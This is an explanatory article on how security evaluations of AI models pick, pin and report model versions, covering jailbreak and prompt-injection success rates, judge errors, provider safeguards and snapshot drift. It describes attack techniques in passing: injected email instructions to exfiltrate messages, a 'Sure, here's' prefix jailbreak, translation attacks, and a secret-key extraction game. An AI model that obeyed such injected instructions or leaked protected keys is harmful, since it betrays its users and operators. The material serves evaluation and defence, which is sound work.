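# Choosing and version-freezing models in reproducible AI security evaluations

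## What exactly is tested when a model's security is evaluated?

A security evaluation of an AI model tests how the model behaves under attack or how well it can carry out attacks itself. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes, companies and academic researchers run them before and after release. Most of the models tested are large language models, which generate text piece by piece and can also operate software tools. The published result is usually a number, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, next to a model name. That number depends on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the scoring rule, but the name often identifies only part of this.

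Researchers access models in two ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run the model on suitable hardware.

### Resistance to attack and ability to attack

Tests of resistance mostly use jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. This can be as simple as telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides an instruction in material that the model reads during a task. Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden text instructing the model to send out recent internal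 messages. A tester can stage this harmlessly with a fake inbox and check whether the model sent any mail.

Tests of ability often use capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a short string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable practice program, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and returns the string. The British government's AI Security Institute used such challenges and simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges and completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against a defended network.

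### From attempts to a success rate

To compute an attack success rate (ASR), an evaluator needs a set of goals, such as fifty harmful requests, a number of attempts at each goal, and a judge that labels every outcome a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a short program or another model. The term is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the rate usually counts goals and not individual attacks. In the common version, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out formally, a goal counts as reached if at least one response passes the judge:

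ASR = (goals with at least one success within K attempts) / (all goals tested)

Anthropic reports the success rate of prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios in coding tasks, 8,000 in all. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45. These successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 32.5% of scenarios.

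More attempts raise the per-goal figure even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. The formula is only an illustration, because real attackers adapt and goals differ in difficulty, but the effect has distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one on the same Llama 2 model. The paper used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only a single response for the established one. In a separate experiment, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

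The scoring rule can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested a known attack, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that rule the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A judge model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 4 of the 150 as successes (2.7%). The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. The study had no independent labels to check either rule against, so the 2.7% is also an estimate.

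Judges also make different mistakes on different models. If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, the measured rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half of the time on two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. The second system therefore appears safer, although attacks succeed equally often on both.

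A single jailbreak run can involve several models, each with its own version and settings. In one attack by Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker model (Vicuna-13B) refined the prompts, a target model (Llama 2) received them, and a judge model (Qwen3-30B) judged each round.

### One request through a hosted service

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it generates. Users of a hosted model can access the weights only through a larger system. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted organizations. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure what the weights can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets. Safeguards can greatly change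 a test's results. In 129 browser scenarios with an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic found that injected instructions succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without additional safeguards and in none with its strongest set switched on.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) documents what a caller sends to the model through Anthropic's API and what the caller gets back. The request contains a model name, claude-fable-5, and the caller's message. It can also contain a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the message) and a list of tools. Routing software then passes the request to some part of the provider's infrastructure. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that the route for hosted models can depend on region, account type or a staged rollout.

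The input filters come next. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes them as classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests or outputs in restricted areas. They check files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so a document in the conversation can trigger a block.

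If nothing in the input triggers a classifier, the model's weights assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling step picks one. The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are picked. This repeats until the answer is complete, though a classifier can still cut it off partway. When the output contains a call to a tool, such as a web search, the result is added as new input and the process starts over.

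In Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model answers blocked requests unless the user has turned switching off. Through the API, the caller gets a refusal unless the request named a fallback model. An evaluator who asked for Fable 5 can therefore receive text from different weights. The response includes a field identifying the model that answered and a usage record listing each model that processed the request. Once a conversation has switched, though, later answers contain no marker of the switch, and Bricken and colleagues advise developers to rely on the usage record. A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model have the same stop reason, and only an additional field, which can be empty, distinguishes them.

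The way evaluators count blocked questions has already affected published scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two results that the testing company Vals AI obtained for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. Security evaluators face the same choice more often than evaluators of scientific knowledge do, because the filters target attack prompts.

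The table compares what an outside evaluator can see of each layer with what the same person controls when running a downloaded model.

| Layer | Hosted model, through an API | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | The name requested, and the name in the response | The exact files |
| Routing, hardware, serving software | Mostly hidden | The evaluator's own choice |
| System prompt | The caller's own text; provider's text only if published | The evaluator's own text |
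| Input and output filters | That a block occurred, sometimes its category | None, unless the evaluator adds them |
| Weights | Hidden | Present as files |
| Sampling | The settings that the provider exposes | All settings |
| Tools | Those that the caller supplies, and their results | Those that the evaluator supplies |

The hidden layers change independently of the model. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its own apps and on its own platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow, so for a while the same model name led to different filters depending on where a request was sent. Anthropic's apps also have their own system prompt, which the company revises after launch. For example, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, among the newest models.

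With a downloaded model, the evaluator can record most of this. For two of their targets, Nguyen and colleagues report the program that ran the models (Ollama), the temperature (0.8), the limits on which tokens the sampler may consider, the repetition penalty, the context length (2,048 tokens) and the random seed, so a second team can use the same values. However, a model run on a researcher's machine may behave differently from a commercial product that adds filters and prompts to the same weights.

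### Versions, settings and repeated tests

Developers save a model's weights many times during and after training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. One public name can cover more than one checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested what it called a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview a month after the model's launch, and that it did better than the earlier one. Many providers offer customers snapshots, which are versions with a fixed and usually dated name, and aliases, which are undated names that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. In a hypothetical example, "model-x-2026-03-01" would be a snapshot and "model-x" an alias. Usage varies, and Anthropic's system card uses "snapshots" for states saved during training, which are called checkpoints here.

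The configuration is everything besides the weights that can change the tested behaviour. It includes the system prompt, safeguards, tools, sampling settings, serving software and reasoning effort (how much text a model may generate to work through a problem before it answers). Freezing or pinning a version means fixing the weights and configuration together, so that every run uses the same system. In *Chasing Shadows*, a review of security research with language models, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn that providers often mention minor updates only in a changelog. They call for every report to give the exact snapshot, commit ID (which identifies one revision of the files) or access date. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, recommends that evaluators also give the judge model's version and prompt.

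These details determine what a second team can check. Under the definitions of the computing society ACM, an independent group reproduces a result by obtaining it with the original authors' materials and setup, and replicates it by obtaining it with materials of its own. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so older papers may use them in the opposite sense. For AI models, reproduction means running the same evaluation on the same frozen system, and replication means testing the same claim with a new setup or on another model. If a provider retunes a filter between the two tests, the second team will believe it is reproducing the result when it is testing a different system. If the numbers then disagree, the team cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the service changed.

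### How software security fixes its objects

Conventional software security handles this problem better. When someone discloses a vulnerability, it gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that names the affected versions of the product. An administrator can compare the installed version with the entry to see whether the warning applies. For a single file, auditors use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, which in practice changes whenever the contents do. Such identifiers let a later reader determine which system a finding was about. Ristea and Mavroudis call the property that makes this possible referential stability, and stress that the identifiers do not make software secure.

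Software engineers had to build tools to make references to code stable. In 2016, thousands of programs that fetched a small package called left-pad by name broke when it was removed from a public registry. Developers now use lockfiles, which list exact versions, and hashes, which tie a version to its contents. In Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, a branch moves with the newest work, a tag is supposed to stay fixed although its owner can move it, and a commit hash is computed from the content. An alias for a hosted model behaves like a branch, and a dated snapshot is closer to a tag. Nobody outside the provider can compute the equivalent of a commit hash because outsiders don't have the files, and even a hash of the weights would leave out the prompts and filters.

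A researcher planning a security evaluation has to decide which models to test, what to hold fixed during testing, and what to conclude about models that were not tested. Evertz and colleagues call a failure in the second decision model ambiguity, which means that a report gives too little detail to identify the exact model instance. A failure in the third is the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about another, or about a whole class of models, without evidence that the result carries over.

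## How do researchers choose which models to test?

Researchers should choose models to fit the claim they want to make. A claim about one product requires testing only that product, while a claim about "current language models" requires models from more than one developer, even if a single developer could supply fifty. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing before they develop or run any tests. The guide covers automated capability tests but not attempts to break safeguards, though the advice applies equally well to those.

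### Matching the models to the claim

Researchers making a claim about one deployed product need to test it as customers get it, with the provider's prompts and filters switched on. Testing other models does not help support the claim, and testing the weights alone is a poor substitute. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that its developer, Z.ai, also serves to users. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security. The findings therefore apply to companies that host GLM-5.2 themselves, and much less to Z.ai's customers.

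One model is enough to show that an attack can work, provided the model normally refuses harmful requests. The smaller Llama 2 model tested by Chouldechova and colleagues would be a bad choice because, when sampled at high randomness, it answered most harmful requests without any jailbreak. One success can also show that a model is able to carry out attacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed.

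A claim about current models in general needs evidence from many developers' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in late 2025 in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by prompt injection. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only 4.8% of attacks on it succeeded. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its raw capability does. The correlation they found between capability and success rate was −0.31, which was not statistically significant, but with only 13 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 in size to reach significance. One model from each of five developers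 is therefore a better sample than five sizes of Llama, and results from models that nobody uses any more can't support a claim about current ones.

To show that a defence helps, researchers have to run the same model with and without it, under the same attacks. The model must be vulnerable enough to leave room for improvement. If attacks succeed only 0.5% of the time, even a perfect defence would prevent just one success in 200 attempts. The model must also be capable enough to understand the attack. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran jailbreaks on six hosted models and five downloadable ones, most of the latter with 6 to 8 billion parameters. In 20.3% of matched cases, the downloadable models gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the version rewritten by an attack, compared with 4.2% for the hosted models. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the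 downloadable models. When researchers test a defence on such a model, they can mistake the model's failure to understand an attack for an effect of the defence.

The late-2025 competition tested SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, but not the Llama model Meta built it on. Without that undefended version for comparison, the results can't show how much the training helped.

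A comparison between developers needs models that occupy a similar place in each company's range, and testers have to treat their safeguards alike. Comparing one company's flagship with another's budget model mostly shows that the budget model is cheaper. To choose a US model for a cost comparison with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) excluded every US model that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and the two models had close overall scores in CAISI's own tests, at 749 and 800. CAISI did not define "significantly", which makes the rule harder to reuse.

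Trends need models of different ages that have taken the same tests. A dozen models from a single month are useless for this. CAISI's trend lines for GLM-5.2 rest on 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This puts all models on one scale even when some results are missing. CAISI then fits a line for each country through its frontier models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. A model counts as frontier if it beat every earlier model from the same country. This selection suits claims about the most capable models, but it would be wrong for claims about the average model on the market because it leaves out every other release.

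Competition results make poor trend data unless some models and tasks stay the same. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect prompt injection in a competition that the same host, the company Gray Swan, held in spring 2025. In the 2026 paper, even the most vulnerable model had a rate of 8.5%. These two rates can't show how much security improved, because the organizers had changed the scenarios and the models, and in most scenarios the later participants also had to hide the attack from the user. Gray Swan has since held several more rounds, the latest in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the newest models for every round. That keeps the contest relevant, but to measure progress the organizers would also have to rerun a few old models on a few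 old scenarios each time.

### Criteria that pull in different directions

Researchers who choose the newest models may get results that nobody can check. The spring 2025 competition had 22 target models, several of them unreleased at the time. The organizers later turned the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. These were the competition models that had become publicly available and some additions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, so at least five of the original 22 are missing from the rerun.

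Most providers let the caller switch a model's reasoning, or "thinking", on or off, so researchers must also choose a setting. Dziemian and colleagues switched thinking off so that models without the feature would not be at a disadvantage, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, and they suggest that robustness may rise with capability inside a family. But of the three, only Haiku had thinking on, so the comparison varied both the model and the setting. Thinking seems to have helped Kimi K2, since a set of proven attacks succeeded 30% of the time with it and 35% without. If it also helped Haiku, the real gap between the sizes is wider than the published one. Switching thinking off also makes the test less realistic for customers who leave it on.

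The type of input can also restrict the choice of models. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign-70B can't process images, so they weren't tested on the eight scenarios in which an agent works from screenshots. Their overall rates cover 29 scenarios, compared with 37 for most other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on the eight screenshot scenarios, with a rate of 16.2%. It would still have ranked as the most vulnerable model without them, but by a much smaller margin.

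Open-weight models give researchers more control and support more kinds of attack. In Hong and colleagues' study, four of the 20 attacks and four of the nine defences need access to a model's internals, so the researchers could run them only on the five downloadable models. Small models are cheap to run, but they have the comprehension problem described above. Large models need powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips, which a university group may not be able to rent for long.

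Costs also multiply. Hong and colleagues crossed every model with every compatible attack and defence:

6 × 17 × 6 + 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,662 combinations

The researchers tested 11 of the 163 models their software supports. They used 17 attack settings for hosted models and 21 for downloadable ones, with 6 and 10 defence settings respectively, each including a run with none. They ran 100 harmful requests for each combination of model, attack setting and defence setting, which produced 166,200 outputs. One more hosted model would have added 10,200 outputs, and one more downloadable model 21,000.

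Popularity and capability can also lead researchers to choose different models. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. But a month after release, it had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. An institute that tracks the frontier would clearly choose it, while a team that wanted to know which weaknesses affect the most users would have skipped it. Download counts are only a rough guide to popularity, since they exclude everyone who uses a model through a hosted service.

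Some models are unavailable to most researchers. A provider's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards without permission, and a researcher who ignores them can lose their account during a study. Government institutes often get more access than other researchers. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran capability tests on versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards disabled, and ran security tests on the public configurations of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each setup suits the claim it supports, but an independent team can repeat only the security tests.

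The way a model is hosted can limit even government evaluations. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. The two institutes published their assessment on July 23, and ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based on one 41-task benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

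### How actual evaluations chose

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two jailbreak benchmarks from 2024, differ widely in how many models they test. Hong and colleagues count 32 target models and 18 attacks in HarmBench, and four models, four attacks, five defences and six judges in JailbreakBench. Combining every option would give 576 model-attack pairs for HarmBench and 80 combinations of model, attack and defence for JailbreakBench. HarmBench's larger list suits claims about how vulnerability varies between models. Four models are enough to find out whether a defence can work and whether judges disagree, but not to describe the field. AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests prompt injection on agents that call tools in a simulated environment, so models that can't call tools reliably are unsuitable, even if they are popular as chatbots.

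More recent evaluations differ mainly in who decided what to test. The table sets out two competitions and four government assessments.

| Evaluation | Models | Developers | Basis for the choice | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 | 8 | "Frontier" models, some unreleased | Competition ended April 6, 2025; paper in July |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13, plus 2 in a rerun | 9 | Major hosted and open-weight models | Competition in late 2025; paper in March 2026 |
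| CAISI on DeepSeek | 3 Chinese, 4 US | 3 | Government order to evaluate Chinese frontier models | About 8 months after the release of the oldest, R1 |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | 1, plus 7 for comparison | 5 | New model at the Chinese frontier | 36 days after release |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 1, plus a changing comparison group | Varies by test | New open-weight model, compared with past frontier models | 22 days after release |
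| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 1, plus a comparison group | Varies by test | Moonshot's latest model | 7 days after release |

The delay matters most for claims about current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the March 2026 paper, had already appeared in the July 2025 paper. By the time the later paper came out, Google had a successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers included in a rerun of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in the competition. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and against Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. Readers who took the headline figure to describe Google's newest model would have greatly overestimated its vulnerability.

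The choice of comparison models can affect the result as much as the choice of the model being evaluated. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the US frontier models it tested. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for these figures, so the gap can't be the result of picking DeepSeek's weakest model.

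CAISI's announcement refers to "U.S. models", but the American side is harder to defend as a sample because it included only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the competition of late 2025, those two companies' models were among the most robust, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable than every Chinese model on the list. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, so this doesn't refute CAISI's numbers, but it does suggest that they support a narrower claim about DeepSeek compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. The order for the evaluation came from President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". Evaluators working under these conditions have particular reason to publish the rule they used to choose the American models.

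The competitions also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the late-2025 competition, and eight of the 13 models came from these four companies. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also among the paper's authors. The organizers sensibly gave every model a random name that differed between participants, so nobody could favor a sponsor's model or single out a rival's. They also gave most models a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. However, random names don't prevent bias in the choice of which models to test.

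### Selection errors and what it costs to avoid them

Choosing models for convenience is probably the most common error. A team tests whatever it already has credits for, or whatever fits on its one graphics card, and then draws conclusions about LLMs in general. Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found the surrogate fallacy, generalizing from tested models to untested ones, in more than 20% of them. The easiest remedy is to limit the claim to the models tested, for example by naming Llama-3.1-8B in the title if that was the only one.

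Dropping models after seeing the results is worse, because readers can't detect it. Suppose an attack succeeds at rates of 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2% on ten models. The average is 29%. If the researchers leave out the four lowest as "unsuitable targets", the average rises to 45%, even though every remaining number is accurate. Hong and colleagues found a similar effect with attack methods. On their downloadable models, attacks written with the help of another language model seemed to outperform other kinds, but this reversed when the researchers left out one method, GPTFUZZER.

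Adding a model late can also distort a comparison. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 competition towards the end, and the organizers caution that this may have inflated its attack success rate, since participants had already had weeks to learn what works. In the late-2025 competition, GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave, so its rate reflects a different set of scenarios from most of the others.

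The remedy is to fix the list before testing, ideally in a dated public document. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks, but looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on those DeepSeek had selected for its own report. Selective reporting by DeepSeek is only one possible explanation. CAISI's set included non-public tests, and a model may do worse on those because its training data contained answers to the public ones. Outsiders can't check this because they can't run the non-public tests.

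A fixed list of models goes stale within months, which is mostly not a problem for a fixed list of benchmarks. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing a rule, such as "each developer's most capable generally available model on the first day of testing", and an order of substitutes. They can still add a model that comes out later if they report it separately. The remaining drawback is that a preregistered list commits the team to publishing the models on which the attack failed, which can be embarrassing.

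Some exclusions are unavoidable, but reporting them takes very little effort. CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the DeepSeek cost comparison and explained why. Its cost method could not yet handle the scoring of one, and the GPT-5.4 mini run on the other had technical problems. These explanations let readers judge whether the exclusions favoured either side. Teams could prevent most suspicion of bias by giving a similar one-line reason for each model they considered and dropped.

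Whether researchers can develop an attack on the same models they report results for depends on what they want to claim. Real attackers can practise on a public model for as long as they like, so a test of how well one product withstands a determined attacker should use an attack tuned to that product. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2. It took 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used a set of development scenarios to choose the best one for each model, attacker goal and hiding place. It then measured the success rate on separate test scenarios, so luck in the selection could not inflate the figure. However, each attack was still chosen for the model under test. To claim that an attack works on models in general, a team has to try it on models that played no part in its development. The 2025 benchmark partly met this standard, since its attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither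 of which had been in the competition.

Ranking held-out models alongside models the attacks were developed on favours the held-out ones. In the rerun that added Gemini 3 Pro, the 2,679 attacks included those that had originally beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none that participants had developed on Gemini 3 Pro. The set contains at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 9 × 41 = 369 were developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all of these succeeded again, removing them would lower that model's attack success rate from 45% to about 36%. This is still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's 16%, so the newer model remains more resistant to the attacks in this set.

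Held-out models are expensive because the team pays for development runs that it can't report as results. The choice of development model also affects how well attacks transfer. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas no attack from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, a partner in the project, stresses the same asymmetry. Attacks developed on a robust model are therefore more useful, but they take longer to find. Participants in the competition averaged about 200 attempts per success against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Holding out a model also means holding out other models from the same developer, because these tended to share weaknesses in the spring 2025 competition.

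### Eight models for one claim

Suppose a small team wants to claim that a fixed set of instructions hidden in emails can make the leading models of most major AI developers forward private messages. The team uses fake inboxes and has a budget of 10,000 runs, each a single attempt at a single task. Because the claim is about current models from different developers, the team should test one leading model from each company and leave out smaller versions. It also needs separate models for developing the attacks, and these must come from companies that don't appear in the results.

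For development, the team could use Z.ai's newest GLM model and a cheap Amazon Nova model that can call tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood automated attacks longer than the other open-weight models it tested, but not as long as the closed US models, so it offers some resistance to practise against. The team could use Nova to find bugs in the test itself. Developing against a Claude model would probably yield stronger attacks, but the team could then no longer use Anthropic as a held-out developer.

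The reported results would come from six flagship models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A provider's flagship is its most capable model that can call tools and is available to any paying customer through an API on the day the team publishes its list. The team keeps each provider's default reasoning setting because the claim is about models as customers find them. It includes DeepSeek and Moonshot partly because they have released the weights of earlier flagships. If they do so again, other researchers will be able to rerun part of the study. The team leaves out Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere for lack of money, and the paper should mention this.

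With 20 email scenarios, 10 attacks and five repeats, each reported model takes 1,000 runs, or 6,000 for all six. The team sets aside 3,000 runs for development and 600 for control runs without hidden instructions, to check that every model can do the email task. That leaves 400 for technical failures. The team could test ten models with the same 6,000 runs by cutting the repeats from five to three. But the extra repeats matter more for this claim than extra models, because many successful attacks from the late-2025 competition failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model.

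Before the first run, the team also decides what counts as success. A model is vulnerable if at least one attack works in three or more of its five repeats in the same scenario, and the claim holds if four or more of the six models are vulnerable. Chance alone will rarely produce this result. If every attack independently had a 2% chance of working on each run, a model tested on 200 pairs of attack and scenario would count as vulnerable about 1.5% of the time. If a provider withdraws its flagship during the study, the team replaces it with that company's next most capable model. If a provider closes the team's account, the team reports the gap and still requires four vulnerable models.

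If the attacks fail on all six models, the team can report that attacks written on GLM and Nova did not transfer to them, but it can't conclude that the six models are safe, because an attacker who developed attacks on them directly might do better.

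## How much do security results change with the version and the settings?

A model's version and settings can change a security result as much as the choice of model. In published experiments, results from two snapshots of one hosted model have differed by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 11. Results from two builds of one downloadable model have differed by almost 50 points. In one case, most of a judge model's verdicts on a set of stored answers were reversed when only the description of the request changed.

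### Ten snapshots in a secret-key game

Evertz and colleagues used a simple game to measure how the model snapshot affects security. The system prompt gives the model a secret key, such as 1337, and tells it to keep the key secret. The attacker tries to get the key, for instance by claiming to have authorization. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the answer, so the test needs no judge model. The researchers ran about 1,000 attacks on each snapshot, split evenly among 16 types, including prompt injections and elaborate jailbreaks. They drew the system prompts at random from a pool of 1,000 variants and set the temperature to 0.1. They tested every snapshot of four OpenAI models that was available in July 2025.

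| Model | Attack success rate by snapshot, oldest first |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (1106), 16.11% (0125) |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (0314), 8.05% (0613) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (1106-preview), 2.13% (0125-preview), 2.31% (2024-04-09) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (2024-05-13), 0.10% (2024-08-06), 0.20% (2024-11-20) |

The newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key more than three times as often as the older one, although their names are less than three months apart (November 6, 2023 and January 25, 2024). If all attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n attempts, is

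(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For GPT-3.5 Turbo this gives 11.5 points, with an interval from 8.9 to 14.1. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because attacks of the same type may tend to succeed or fail together. But even if the 1,000 attempts carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would run from about 3 to 20 points and still exclude zero.

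The other models changed much less. GPT-4's rate fell by 1.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 1.0, so the two snapshots may be equally robust. The three rates for GPT-4 Turbo lie within half a point of each other, which is also well within what chance would produce. GPT-4o's rate fell from about ten successes in 1,000 to one, a tenfold drop but less than one percentage point. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this is weak evidence because the table allows eight comparisons between snapshots of the same model, and one of them could easily look significant by chance.

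Evertz and colleagues describe the differences outside GPT-3.5 Turbo as smaller but still notable, a stronger claim than the numbers can support. They also call their results "illustrative lower bounds". The results are illustrative, but nothing in the design makes them lower bounds, since other models and tasks could vary less. The game shows that an update can make a model much easier to attack under the same family name, but not that most updates do.

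### "GPT-4" as a hate-speech detector

In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting waves of hateful posts on X. In this method, a model answers a series of guiding questions about each post before deciding whether it is hateful. The original paper named its model only as GPT-4, so they ran the method with three candidate models. They used posts about COVID-19 vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They adjusted the method on the first quarter of each wave and tested it on the second.

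Precision is the share of flagged posts that were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. The published percentages fit a test set of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful, and the last two columns of the table are calculated on that assumption.

| Snapshot | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Hateful posts found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.70% | 87.07% | 82.05% | 128 | 19 |
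| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.16% | 95.52% | 41.03% | 64 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.45% | 88.07% | 61.54% | 96 | 13 |

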